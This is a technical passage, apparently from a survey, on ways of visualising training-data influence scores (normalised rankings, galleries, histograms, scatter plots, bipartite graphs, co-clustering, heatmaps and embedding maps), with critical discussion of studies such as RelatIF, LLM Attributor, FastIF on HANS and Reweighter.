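RelatIF, the method Barshan and colleagues used for the second list, limits how far a training example may move the model. Giving the example extra weight ε changes the test loss by ε times its influence, apart from the sign, and moves the parameters by a distance of ε‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. If this distance can be at most δ, the largest allowed weight is δ/‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖. The largest possible change in test loss is therefore δ times

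influence / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖.

Since δ is the same for every training example, this ratio determines the ranking. A second version limits the average squared change in the loss instead of how far the parameters move. It divides the influence by the square root of the training example's influence on itself. The two versions gave similar lists in the researchers' experiments.

Normalisation makes the lists much more varied. For the small image classifier described earlier, RelatIF raised the number of different training images in the top-five lists from 4,869 to about 26,500. The model gave an average probability of over 0.91 to the labels of the newly selected images, so RelatIF mostly selects images that the model fits well.

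Barshan and colleagues also checked whether normalising the scores selects images with less effect on the test loss. They trained a logistic regression on handwritten digits, removed the most helpful training image for each of 100 test images, and retrained. On average, the test loss rose by 0.0106 for images chosen by ordinary influence and by about 0.0085 for those chosen by RelatIF, a gap smaller than the standard errors. Removing the images chosen by ordinary influence moved the parameters about ten times as far. The images chosen by RelatIF therefore had a similar effect on the test image and far less effect on everything else, at least in this simple model.

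Normalised lists often differ from the results of a similarity search, though the two can look alike. In the image classifier, at most 5.6% of RelatIF's selections were also among the test image's nearest neighbours in pixel space. For the digits, the overlap was 26–35%.

### What normalisation leaves in and takes out

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) offers an explanation for why RelatIF avoids outliers. For a model with a single output, an example's gradient is its residual times the gradient of the output. The residual appears in both the influence score and the length that divides it, so it cancels. A mislabelled example's large error therefore doesn't raise its score.

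Normalising the score cancels the size of the residual but keeps its sign. The score can therefore still depend on the training label, although Tailor and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. In the toy model from earlier, A and C have the same input but different labels, and their cosines with T1 are +1 and −1. B has a residual of zero, so its cosine is zero divided by zero. An example with a tiny residual can have a cosine of 1, even though removing it would barely change the model.

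Dividing by the gradient's length also removes only one reason for an example to appear everywhere. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026), a study of music-generating models, points out that a training gradient can score highly because it lines up with a direction that many outputs share. In the example with S and T, a training gradient of (1, 1) would have a cosine of 0.71 with both test examples, whatever its length. Chang and colleagues' correction for question templates, described earlier, deals with this second cause.

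Cosines are now a common choice. *Influcoder* (2026) uses them to avoid overweighting training examples with large gradients. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares two top-ten lists for one test image. Influence functions often returned atypical images with high loss, while gradient cosines returned images that looked like the test image. But the cosine method also left out the curvature, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from normalisation.

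Whether to normalise depends on what the list is for. Barshan and colleagues acknowledge that someone cleaning a dataset may want to see the mislabelled outliers. They argue that normalised lists suit people who want an explanation, but did not test this with users.

### Galleries from different methods

Tailor and colleagues made galleries of influential training images for CIFAR-10 test images, including frogs, aeroplanes and deer. Influence functions with EK-FAC mostly returned images of the same class as the test image. TracIn did too, though it included a truck among the aeroplanes. TRAK, which compresses gradients with a random matrix and treats the network as a kind of logistic regression, also returned birds, dogs and a horse.

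TRAK's gallery looks worse, but that is weak evidence about how well the method finds training images that affect a prediction. In a separate test, Tailor and colleagues restricted each method to training images from the test image's class, removed the images it ranked highest and retrained the model. TRAK came close to the best methods at finding images whose removal made the model misclassify the test image.

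An ordinary ranked list can also waste space on near-duplicates, because each training example is scored separately. InfoGain, one of the methods Tailor and colleagues propose, selects examples one at a time. It starts with the example that would most reduce uncertainty about the prediction, then recalculates how much each remaining example would further reduce it.

Suppose two identical images would each reduce the variance of the prediction by 0.50 on their own, and a third, unrelated image would reduce it by 0.45. A ranked list would show the two copies first. In a simple version of the calculation, once InfoGain has selected one copy, the other would reduce the variance by only 0.17, so the unrelated image comes second. However, InfoGain's scores have no sign, so they show that an image was informative about the prediction but not whether the image supported it.

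Yang and colleagues compared four methods on a handwritten 4 that looks like a 9. Their own method, Integrated Influence, addresses a problem with influence functions, which give a score of zero to examples the model fits exactly, like B in the toy model. It starts from altered training labels and moves them gradually towards the real ones, adding up each example's effect on the test loss at each step.

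To find supporting images, the researchers first adjust the model so that it is less sure the test image is a 4, then use its predictions as the starting labels. To find conflicting images, they make the model more sure. Because the two halves of the gallery come from separate calculations, scores in one half may not be comparable with those in the other.

The supporting images from Integrated Influence resembled the test image, and all eight conflicting images were 9s that looked like 4s. The other three methods gave more mixed lists. But when Yang and colleagues used the scores to predict the losses of retrained models, the rank correlation was only 0.16 for Integrated Influence, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for the others. The images make the method's advantage look larger than it is.

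Some convincing galleries don't use influence scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves the training passages whose internal representations are most similar to an output, and describes this as a proxy for influence, not a causal account. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, don't even use the diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. For each small patch of a generated image, their method finds similar patches in the training images, then adds up the similarities for each training image.

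Choosing training images by similarity produces the same gallery for every model trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues defend this by arguing that different models use a dataset in similar ways. When they removed the top 1,000 training images and retrained, the generated image changed about as much as when they removed the images chosen by a strong gradient-based method. So similarity can be a good guess at influence. But a gallery made this way won't show that one model learned something different from another, and readers can't tell from the pictures that the gallery was chosen by similarity.

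### Histograms and side-by-side comparison

*LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python library that combines ranked lists with histograms for text generated by fine-tuned language models. The library runs in computational notebooks, which are documents that contain both code and its output.

The user highlights the words to explain, such as one phrase in a long answer. The library then uses DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions, to estimate how giving each training document more weight during fine-tuning would change the probability of those words. A positive score means the document makes them more likely.

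Lee and colleagues found that DataInf worked poorly for free-form prompts. They believe the main reason is that the order of the training documents affects the gradients. They therefore shuffle the documents repeatedly during fine-tuning, save a checkpoint at each shuffle and take the median score across the checkpoints. This makes the scores steadier, but unlike TracIn's sum, the median doesn't reflect a strong effect that a document had at only one checkpoint.

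The display has three parts:

- **Ranked lists.** By default, these show the two documents with the highest scores and the two with the lowest, and the user can show up to ten of each. Each entry gives the document's number, score and first few words. Clicking on it opens the full text and any stored details, such as a web address.
- **Keywords.** The library shows ten words from the displayed supporting documents and ten from the conflicting ones. It chooses them by TF-IDF, a measure that favours words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. Pointing at a word highlights the documents that contain it.
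- **A histogram of all the scores.** Pointing at a bar highlights the documents in it.

The keywords summarise only the documents shown in the list, so they leave out any below its cut-off. The histogram covers the whole training set and shows whether the top document scores far above the others or only slightly above hundreds of them. Influence scores in large language models are often heavy-tailed, with a few documents scoring far above the rest.

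In a histogram of influence scores, the few documents with scores far from zero are easy to miss, because a bar for one document is almost invisible beside a bar for thousands. The documents in the tall bar near zero can also matter more than their individual scores suggest. A thousand scores of 0.001 add up to 1, more than three times the score of a single document at 0.3, although the effect of removing those thousand documents together may differ from this sum.

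The library can also compare the model's output with an edited version of it. Lee and colleagues illustrate the intended use with a scenario they wrote, not a user study. In the scenario, a developer called Megan has fine-tuned a version of the language model LLaMA 2 on articles about recent disasters. When people ask what caused the 2023 Hawaii wildfires, the model occasionally answers "dry weather" but often repeats a conspiracy theory about "directed-energy weapons".

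Megan edits one answer into the other and views them side by side. Most of the top documents for "dry weather" have little to do with the Hawaii fires. The top document for "directed-energy weapons", number 1388, is a social media post spreading the conspiracy theory. The scores for "dry weather" cluster around zero, while those for "directed-energy weapons" skew positive. Megan concludes that the post is the main cause of the false answer and that the training data contains too little accurate information about the fires. She deletes the post, adds reliable articles and fine-tunes the model again. It then consistently gives accurate answers.

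Megan makes two changes at once, so the scenario doesn't establish that deleting the post was necessary. Adding the new articles might have been enough. The histogram also complicates her conclusion, since its lean towards positive scores suggests that many documents gave the phrase some support. The published screenshot lists three supporting documents for "dry weather" but only one for "directed-energy weapons", so a reader can't tell whether another conspiracy post scored nearly as high.

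The widths of the two histograms are also hard to compare. Each score depends on the gradient of the highlighted phrase, so a phrase with a large gradient can have a wide histogram even if no document is especially relevant to it. Each histogram's lean to one side of zero is safer to compare, because scaling up all the scores doesn't change their signs.

In a second scenario, a college technologist checks a model's definition of an IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public. One of the two top training documents quotes a Wikipedia definition that agrees with the model's, and he decides the model's definition is credible. The list helped him find a text to check, but the high score doesn't measure whether that text is accurate, and the conspiracy post also had the top score.

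### Scatter plots of the digit classifier

A scatter plot draws one point for each training document, so it can show whether the same documents support both phrases. Two histograms can't show this because they don't identify individual documents.

Koh and Liang drew scatter plots for the digit classifier described earlier to show the effect of leaving out parts of their formula. They chose one image of a 7 and plotted each training image of a 1 or a 7 as a point, with 7s in green and 1s in red. The vertical axis gives the training image's full influence score, and the horizontal axis gives its score with part of the formula left out. If the missing part made no difference, all the points would lie on a diagonal line.

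The first plot leaves out the factor for how badly the model fits the training image, so many well-fitted images spread out along the horizontal line at zero.

The second plot leaves out the inverse Hessian. The harmful 7s mentioned earlier appear as green points on the helpful side of the horizontal axis but the harmful side of the vertical axis. In a ranked list, one or two of them might appear and look like exceptions, but the plot shows that there are many.

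The third plot leaves out both. Apart from a constant, the remaining score depends only on the labels and on how much the two images' pixels overlap. The points lie far from the diagonal, so a search for similar pixels would be a poor substitute for the influence formula here.

The plots compare one formula with another, so they can't show that the full formula is correct. Koh and Liang tested its correctness separately by retraining. They drew the plots for a single, arbitrarily chosen test image, though they report similar trends for others.

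### Influence and distance: dogs and fish

Koh and Liang also used scatter plots to compare two models that had both classified the same fish correctly. The task was to distinguish dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. One model was a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures the similarity of two images as

exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²).

This is 1 if the pixels are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The constant γ controls how quickly it falls. The second model was Inception v3, an image-recognition network. The researchers trained only its top layer.

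Each plot shows the training images' squared pixel distance from the test fish on the horizontal axis and their influence on the vertical axis. For the SVM, influence fell with distance, to almost none for the most distant images. Nearby fish were mostly helpful, and nearby dogs were mostly harmful. We would expect this from the kernel, because the SVM's output is a weighted sum of the test image's similarities to training images, plus a constant.

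Influence depended much less on pixel distance for Inception than for the SVM. Images of both dogs and fish could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful were of dogs. Koh and Liang looked at the two most helpful images for each model and concluded that Inception had picked up on the distinctive features of clownfish, while the SVM had matched images superficially.

Training on a picture of a dog can help a model recognise a fish. Inception's top layer works like a logistic regression on the features from the fixed layers. Training it on a dog lowers the fish score of images with similar features, but it can raise the fish score of images with very different features. The helpful dog pictures did have very different features from the test fish.

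Only the top layer was trained, so the plot shows how the training images affected the use of existing features, not how the network learned those features. The dog and fish pictures came from ImageNet, a large image collection that is also the standard training set for Inception's published features, so some of them may have influenced the network earlier in ways the plot doesn't show.

Using pixel distance as the horizontal axis also favours the SVM, because the SVM measures similarity by pixel distance. Inception's influence scores might look more orderly when plotted against distance in its feature space. Kong and Chaudhuri measured distance in their autoencoder's compressed representation of the digits. In one of their models, the average distance from the test image was 0.94 for the strongest proponents, 1.78 for the strongest opponents and 2.54 for all training images. Distant images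 had little influence in either direction. Distance was therefore a better guide to the size of an image's influence than to its sign.

### Choosing the test example

A scatter plot can show each training example's influence on itself, so there is no need to choose a test example. Kong and Chaudhuri plotted this self-influence against the negative of the loss and found that images with high self-influence tended to have high loss. They then added 1,000 handwritten characters from another dataset to the digits and ranked all the images by self-influence. The ranking separated the added images from the originals with a score of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 1,000 faces added to CIFAR-10, the score was 0.760.

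The other pictures in this section all depend on the choice of test example. Yang and colleagues selected their 4 at random, but it happened to look like a 9, so the row of conflicting 9s is easy to understand. A clearer 4 might have produced a less striking row. Lee and colleagues built their wildfire scenario around an answer with an obvious source in the training data.

Barshan and colleagues show how much the choice can matter with a simple classifier of points on a plane. Under ordinary influence, the same outlier was the top training example for every test point in a large region. Elsewhere, the top example was always one of five other points with high loss. A single ranked list from inside the region would not show that all the neighbouring test points had the same top entry. A reader would need lists for many test points to see this. With RelatIF, 65 points besides the outlier came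 top somewhere, so there is more to compare.

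## Graphs linking many training and test examples

A ranked list covers one test example, so a training example that influences forty predictions appears in forty separate lists. A bipartite graph combines these lists in one drawing, where each edge joins a training node to a test node. The edge's colour shows the sign of the influence score, and its thickness or darkness shows the size.

The graph contains the same numbers as an influence matrix. Each nonzero entry becomes an edge between the training node for its row and the test node for its column. In the graph of the toy matrix, A has a helpful edge to T1 and a harmful edge to T2, C has a harmful edge to T1 and a helpful edge to T2, and B has no edges.

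Two other kinds of graph are easy to confuse with this one. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies networks trained on graph data, where the links are part of the training data rather than measures of influence, and estimates how removing a link would change the model. *D3* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph with only training batches as nodes. An edge from one batch to another gives the change in the second batch's loss after a training step on the first. To a first approximation, the edge in the opposite direction has the same value, because both come from the product of the two batches' gradients, but curvature makes them differ. D3 uses this difference to choose which batch to train on first.

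### MultiNLI and HANS

Guo and colleagues drew bipartite graphs for natural language inference, the task in the earlier example about the manager and the secretary. Researchers call the relationship entailment when the first sentence implies the second.

Their main training set was MultiNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. It has 433,000 sentence pairs, 392,702 of them for training, from ten genres that include fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. For each sentence taken from these sources, crowdworkers wrote one that was definitely correct given the original (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one that was definitely incorrect (contradiction).

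HANS is a set of trick questions for models trained on such data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models take shortcuts, and they wrote templates for sentence pairs on which three particular shortcuts fail:

| Shortcut | Assumes that a sentence implies | Pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
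| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

HANS has 10,000 examples for each shortcut, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. Training on MultiNLI does little to discourage the shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found 2,158 MultiNLI training pairs that fit the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. The four models they trained on MultiNLI almost always answered "entailment" on HANS. On the examples where that answer was wrong, the models mostly scored below 10%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

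### Making the graph affordable

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT for this task. They froze its first nine layers, which left 14.7 million parameters to train. Even so, scoring the whole MultiNLI training set for one test example took more than two hours, so a graph with 400 test examples would have taken over a month.

FastIF, a faster method from Guo and colleagues, finds the training examples whose final-layer features are closest to those of the test example, and computes influence scores only for these. With 1,000 candidates, the time per test example fell to 11 minutes, most of it spent multiplying the inverse Hessian by the test gradient. To speed up this step, they ran the LiSSA method with a single random training example per step and averaged a few independent runs to reduce the noise. This cut the total to about 3 minutes. Running these in parallel on four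 GPUs reduced it to 1.5 minutes, over 80 times faster than the original. At that speed, 400 test examples take about ten hours.

Larger models require much more storage. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) calculates that the gradients of only 10,000 training examples would fill about 140 terabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. To avoid this, its method uses only the gradient at the model's output layer and compresses it.

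### What the graphs contained

Guo and colleagues selected 400 test examples that the model got wrong, 100 from MultiNLI and 100 for each HANS shortcut. Each is connected to its 1,000 candidate training examples, so the graph has 400,000 edges. Test examples lie on the outside of a circular layout and training examples on an inner circle. The layout pulls each training example towards the test examples it is connected to, and some edges pull more strongly than others.

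The edges were lopsided. Most were harmful but weak, and a minority were helpful and much stronger:

| Test examples | Helpful edges | Harmful edges | Average helpful strength ÷ average harmful strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5% | 95% | 25 |
| HANS, subsequence | 8% | 92% | 14 |
| HANS, constituent | 29% | 71% | 2.6 |
| MultiNLI | 27% | 73% | 3.1 |

Guo and colleagues concluded that a few critical helpful examples might be enough to improve the model on HANS. However, this pattern is partly a result of arithmetic. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, so every full column of an influence matrix also adds up to zero, as both columns of the toy matrix do. If only a few examples are helpful, they have to be strong to balance the rest. The graph includes only part of each column, but its helpful and harmful totals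 are still fairly close. For lexical overlap, the helpful edges add up to about 1.3 times the harmful ones, and for the constituent examples the two totals are nearly equal.

So few edges were helpful probably partly because the graphs contain only test examples that the model got wrong. A model that wrongly answers "entailment" is likely to give the pair similar features to training pairs labelled "entailment". The search for nearest neighbours then selects those training pairs as candidates, and they are the ones that push the model towards the wrong answer. Correct predictions might show the opposite pattern, with many weak helpful edges and a few strong harmful ones.

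The table gives strengths as ratios within each row because the raw values are hard to compare between rows. The average helpful edge to a MultiNLI example was about 16 times as strong as one to a lexical overlap example. But the scores also depend on the size of the test gradient, as in the side-by-side histograms, so this doesn't mean that training data matters 16 times as much for MultiNLI. Guo and colleagues warn against comparing these averages across groups. *Unsupervised machine learning of topological phase transitions from experimental data* (2021), which applies influence functions in physics, has a stricter rule that scores should be compared only for the same test example and the same model. Using one thickness scale for all the edges in a graph still encourages readers to compare them across groups.

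### Correlated groups

Guo and colleagues also asked whether the same training examples help or harm different groups of test examples. They averaged each training example's scores over each group, then correlated these averages between groups. The correlations among the three HANS groups were all 0.99. MultiNLI's correlations with the HANS groups were 0.92 for lexical overlap, 0.91 for subsequence and 0.67 for constituent.

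These numbers describe only the training examples with edges to both groups. For lexical overlap and constituent, that was 3,425 of the 29,581 examples with an edge to some lexical overlap example. To count, a training example also has to be a near neighbour of test examples in both groups, so the selection favours pairs of groups that the model treats alike. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this restriction, noting that a training example that influences one group will probably influence another similarly, "if influential at all".

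*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a study of larger language models, avoided this selection by ranking the same set of documents for every question. It found correlated influence between questions that needed the same kind of reasoning, such as finding the slope between two points. Most other pairs of questions, including those that needed different kinds of reasoning, showed no correlation. The task and models were different, so this doesn't refute the 0.99, but it makes it less plausible that influential examples are, as a general rule, influential everywhere.

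### The lexical overlap examples

The researchers drew a second graph for a model trained on HANS itself, with the training examples for each shortcut on a separate inner circle. Lexical overlap examples had noticeably stronger edges, both helpful and harmful, to test examples of all three kinds.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the dataset, in which the lexical overlap shortcut includes the other two as special cases, since any unbroken run of a sentence's words is also made from its words. They conclude that influence graphs can uncover hidden structure in a dataset. But although the shortcuts overlap, the three sets of examples don't, because McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen made sure that the second sentence in a lexical overlap pair was never an unbroken run of words from the first.

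Alternatively, the model may have fitted the lexical overlap examples less well, which would give them strong edges to everything, like the outliers that top many ranked lists. Normalising the scores would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Edges the graph leaves out

FastIF's shortcut misses most of the influential examples. Guo and colleagues scored the full training set for 100 test examples and checked how many of the top-scoring training examples were among the nearest neighbours. The nearest 5,000 included about 20% of them, and the nearest 50,000 about 60%. Random selections of those sizes would include about 1.5% and 15%, so similarity does help to find influential examples. But the graphs used only the nearest 1,000, which can't include more of the top examples than the nearest 5,000, so they are probably missing at least 80% of the strongest edges.

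FastIF's scores had a correlation of more than 0.95 with those from the slower calculation, which shows that they are good approximations for the examples it scores. The correlation doesn't measure how much influence is missed by leaving other examples unscored. A missing edge in the graph may mean that the influence is weak, or that FastIF never calculated it.

Some tools rely on similarity alone. The "influence tracing" feature in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) searches a language model's training data for the documents most similar to the user's prompt and displays them as possible influences. FastIF, by contrast, calculates a score for each neighbour. FastIF's recall figures come from a small classifier and may not apply to ELIA's model, but they are a reason not to treat similar documents as influences.

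### Fine-tuning on the helpful examples

Guo and colleagues tested whether the helpful examples could correct the model's errors. They started with the model trained on MultiNLI and repeated these steps ten times for each HANS group:

1. Pick ten HANS examples from a small set kept apart from the test data.
2. Find the MultiNLI training examples that are most helpful for those ten.
3. Take one training step on ten of the helpful examples.

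Further training on the helpful MultiNLI examples raised average accuracy on HANS by more than 5.8 percentage points, although the model had already seen them all during training. This was about 2.5 points better than the baseline of training directly on the ten HANS examples. Training on harmful examples gave worse results than training on random ones. The helpful examples had a larger effect than the harmful ones, as expected from the edge strengths.

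The improvement was uneven. On lexical overlap, the loss fell but accuracy didn't rise, because the model became less confident in its wrong answers without changing them. This group had the most lopsided edges, so it should have been the clearest case of a few critical examples correcting the model's errors.

Guo and colleagues also ran only three repetitions, and accuracy on HANS varies a great deal between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS lexical overlap pairs where the shortcut fails. If Guo and colleagues started each comparison from the same trained model, this variation doesn't favour either side,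 but a different starting model could give a much larger or smaller gain.

The method can also choose new training data. When Guo and colleagues picked helpful examples from the HANS training set, accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.9 points, 2.8 points more than the baseline. On ANLI, a harder inference dataset, the gain was 2.7 points. Helpful examples made little difference for a model of Amazon reviews, possibly because the examples that guided the search didn't represent the test data well.

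### Reweighter: splitting a collective score

FastIF's graphs are static pictures with hundreds of thousands of edges. *Interactive Reweighting for Mitigating Label Quality Issues* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents Reweighter, a tool that lets users inspect and change a simplified graph.

It is meant for training sets with many wrong labels or too few examples of some classes. One remedy is to weight each training example, with higher weights for those that improve the model's results on a small, trusted set of validation examples. The validation examples serve as the test examples in the graph. But if the validation set itself contains wrong labels, the weights will be wrong too, and a single weight per training example doesn't show which validation example caused the error.

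The weights come from the gradient of the total validation loss with respect to each training example's weight. The total is a sum over validation examples, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

∂(L₁ + … + L_m)/∂wⱼ = ∂L₁/∂wⱼ + … + ∂L_m/∂wⱼ.

Apart from its sign, each term on the right is the influence of one training example on one validation example, and it becomes an edge in the graph.

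The toy model shows why the split is useful. Suppose T1 and T2 are the validation set and influence is measured by gradient similarity. A scores +0.5 for T1 and −0.5 for T2, while C scores −0.5 for T1 and +0.5 for T2, so both have a collective score of zero. The collective scores make both training examples look irrelevant, but the separate edges show that each has opposite influences on T1 and T2. If T2 turns out to be mislabelled and the user reduces its weight to zero, A's score becomes +0.5 and C's becomes −0.5.

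Reweighter first adjusts the weights of the validation examples automatically. It looks for weights that give positive scores to training examples whose labels are probably right and negative scores to those whose labels are probably wrong, while keeping the total weight of each class equal. The initial estimate of which labels are right comes from a confidence measure, so a wrong label with high confidence can distort the weights.

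### Co-clustering

One of Reweighter's test datasets has 36,000 training images of clothing and 140 validation images, so there are about 5 million possible edges between them. The tool reduces this number by co-clustering, which groups the rows and columns of a matrix at the same time.

It first sorts the scores into three categories: positive if they are at least 0.05, negative if they are at most −0.05, and neutral in between. It then looks for groups of training examples and groups of validation examples such that each block, where two groups meet, contains mostly one category. In this small matrix, the rows are training examples and the columns are validation examples:

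| | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | + | − | + | − |
| b | − | + | − | + |
| c | + | − | + | − |
| d | − | + | − | + |

Grouping a with c, b with d, V1 with V3 and V2 with V4 gives four blocks that each contain only one sign. Four strips between groups can then replace 16 edges. More groups make purer blocks but a more complicated picture, and the algorithm chooses the number of groups that gives the shortest total description of the matrix. For the clothing images it found 35 training groups and 14 validation groups, which make 490 blocks.

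Reweighter draws each block as a strip, green for positive and red for negative, whose width shows the sum of the scores in the block. The tool orders the groups to reduce crossings between strips, and shows weak strips in grey until the user points at one of their groups. Like a block average, the sum can hide scores that cancel out, and a wide strip may come from a few strong influences or from thousands of weak ones. The sum also leaves out the joint effects of examples, which *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) measures for several image classifiers.

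Within each group, a validation example's height shows its weight. Training examples with positive weights are above a line, and those with negative weights are below it. A triangle marks a training example whose weight conflicts with its confidence measure, such as a confident example with a negative weight. Selecting an example lists the three strongest positive and three strongest negative influences connected to it.

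### Editing the graph

In Reweighter, the user can correct a validation label, add training examples to the validation set, or mark training examples as good or bad. Dragging a validation example up or down requires its weight to rise or fall by at least 10%. Reweighter then recalculates the weights and marks the largest changes with coloured lines, so the user can spot and undo an edit with bad side effects.

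In the first case study, an expert looked at two groups of clothing images with unusually low validation weights, where some sweaters and knitwear had each other's labels. He corrected nine labels, raised the weights of 11 validation examples and marked 49 training examples. The number of clashes in one training group then went up. By following the coloured lines, he found 12 more mislabelled images that had looked correct because of the old validation labels. Accuracy rose from 71.9% to 72.7%, a gain of only about 12 of the 1,497 test images. It reached 75.4% after more corrections brought the totals to 22 validation labels and 132 marked training examples.

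The second case study used retinal scans with artificially added label errors. An expert and an eye doctor corrected four wrong labels on validation scans with signs of diabetic macular edema. They also found four good training scans with negative weights, all showing a symptom that was missing from the validation examples of their disease. Adding two of these scans to the validation set gave the other two positive weights. Accuracy rose from 65.2% to 68.1%, with most of the gain coming after they added the two scans.

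Reweighter's automatic adjustment works without the picture, but its gains were smaller. In the published comparisons on four image datasets, it improved accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 points over the reweighting method it builds on. On the clothing images, accuracy was 57.8% without reweighting, 70.5% with the existing method and 71.9% with the adjustment.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also had four experts clean the clothing data with both Reweighter and DataDebugger, an earlier tool that spreads the user's corrections to similar training examples. The experts took 34 minutes on average with Reweighter and 89 with DataDebugger, and reached slightly higher accuracy with Reweighter. They supplied about 23 exact labels and 156 simpler good-or-bad judgements for Reweighter, compared with 297 exact labels for DataDebugger. The experts had helped to develop Reweighter, so they may have been unusually good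 at using it. The two tools also use different correction algorithms, so the comparison can't show how much of the saving came from the graph. Testing that would require some experts to use Reweighter's algorithm with a plain list of suspicious examples.

### The same scores as a heatmap

A heatmap draws the influence matrix as a grid, with a coloured cell for each score. The cells never overlap, and a zero appears as a pale cell, whereas in a graph it is only a missing line. A graph makes it easier to follow a chain, for example from a suspicious training example to the validation example that supports it and on to other training examples with the same fault. In a heatmap, the reader has to follow the same chain along a row, then down a column, then along another row.

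The order of the rows and columns determines which patterns a reader can see. Grouping the rows and columns of the small matrix above turns its checkerboard into four solid squares. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) includes a heatmap sorted by class. The researchers trained a network on pictures of clothes, fine-tuned it on one handwritten digit at a time, and measured the change for other digits. Digits of the same class influenced each other most, so they form solid blocks. A fainter block links 2s and 9s, which the network treats as similar. The heatmap is also nearly symmetrical, as expected from the gradient product in D3.

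Large matrices need some summarising in either form. If a heatmap of the clothing data were 1,000 pixels high, each row of pixels would have to represent 36 training images, and averaging their scores would hide a single strong one. A few extreme scores can also stretch the colour scale so far that all the other cells look pale. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) addresses this by measuring how the losses of two examples vary together when the parameters change slightly, then converting the result to a correlation. Every value then lies between −1 and 1, so examples whose losses vary a lot no longer dominate, but the values no longer show the size of the effect.

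### Structure from the layout and the cut-off

The distance between nodes in a graph is often a poor guide to how similar their influence is. Suppose a layout puts the test nodes on a circle and each training node at the average position of the test nodes it influences. A training example with strong edges to two test examples on opposite sides of the circle lands in the centre, and so does one with weak edges to every test example. Moving the test nodes around the circle would separate these two training examples without changing any influence score. In FastIF's second graph, the researchers also chose to place the HANS training examples in three rings, so only the edges are evidence of a difference between the groups.

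The selection of candidates also affects the structure of these graphs. Every test node in FastIF's graphs has 1,000 edges, regardless of how many training examples its prediction depends on. Test examples with similar features share many candidates, so they can appear closely linked even if their influence scores differ.

A cut-off can turn a small difference into a complete separation. These scores differ by only 0.02:

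| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| G | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With a cut-off of 0.05, the graph splits into two unconnected parts, one containing F, W and X and the other containing G, Y and Z. With a cut-off of 0.03, every training example is connected to every test example. Reweighter uses the 0.05 cut-off only to form its groups, and the widths of the strips still come from the original scores. The developers chose 0.05 after trying other values on four datasets.

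Cut-offs also produce hubs, which are nodes with far more edges than the rest. In *Thresholding normally distributed data creates complex networks*, Cantwell, Liu and colleagues (2019) generated random scores for pairs of nodes, with a correlation between scores that share a node, and kept only the pairs above a threshold. The resulting networks had hubs and short paths between nodes, which people often take as signs of complex organisation, but no separate communities. Large training gradients create a similar correlation among influence scores. In the earlier example with an outlier, a cut-off of 2 would leave the outlier connected to test examples S and T and remove J and K.

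There may be no correct threshold. *Valued Ties Tell Fewer Lies* (2011) compared networks before and after applying 20 thresholds. For a network of messages between people, the best threshold depended on which property of the original network the researchers wanted to preserve. *Higher-Order Network Structure Inference* (2025) notes that analysts often choose a threshold by trial and error, and proposes examining a whole range instead. An influence graph could include a slider for this, letting the reader see whether a group remains when the threshold moves from 0.05 to 0.03.

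## Maps that group examples by their influence patterns

A map places two examples close together if the training data influences them in similar ways. Unlike a graph, which draws every influence score as a separate edge, it shows only the examples. A map usually shows either training or validation examples, whereas Reweighter's co-clustering groups both at the same time.

Making a map takes three steps. The first is to describe each test example by its column of the influence matrix, a vector with one score per training example. The second is to measure how similar these vectors are, for example by their cosine. The third is to cluster the examples, or to project them onto a plane so that those with similar vectors are near each other.

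In the toy matrix, T1's influence vector is (0.25, 0, −0.25) and T2's is (−0.25, 0, 0.25), so an influence map would put them at opposite ends. The vectors differ only because the two examples have different labels. Their inputs are identical, so a map of the network's internal activations, which shows how the network represents each input, would put them in the same spot.

### Clustering errors by their causes

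With a million training examples, each vector of influence scores would have a million entries. In *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) compress these vectors by approximating the inverse Hessian using only a few directions. Every example then gets a short vector, usually of 100 numbers, called an influence embedding. The influence score is the dot product of a training example's embedding and a test example's embedding. Wang and colleagues prove that test examples with nearly the same embedding also have nearly the same influence scores across all training examples.

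They then group the test examples with K-means to find those that the model gets wrong for the same reason. K-means repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its points.

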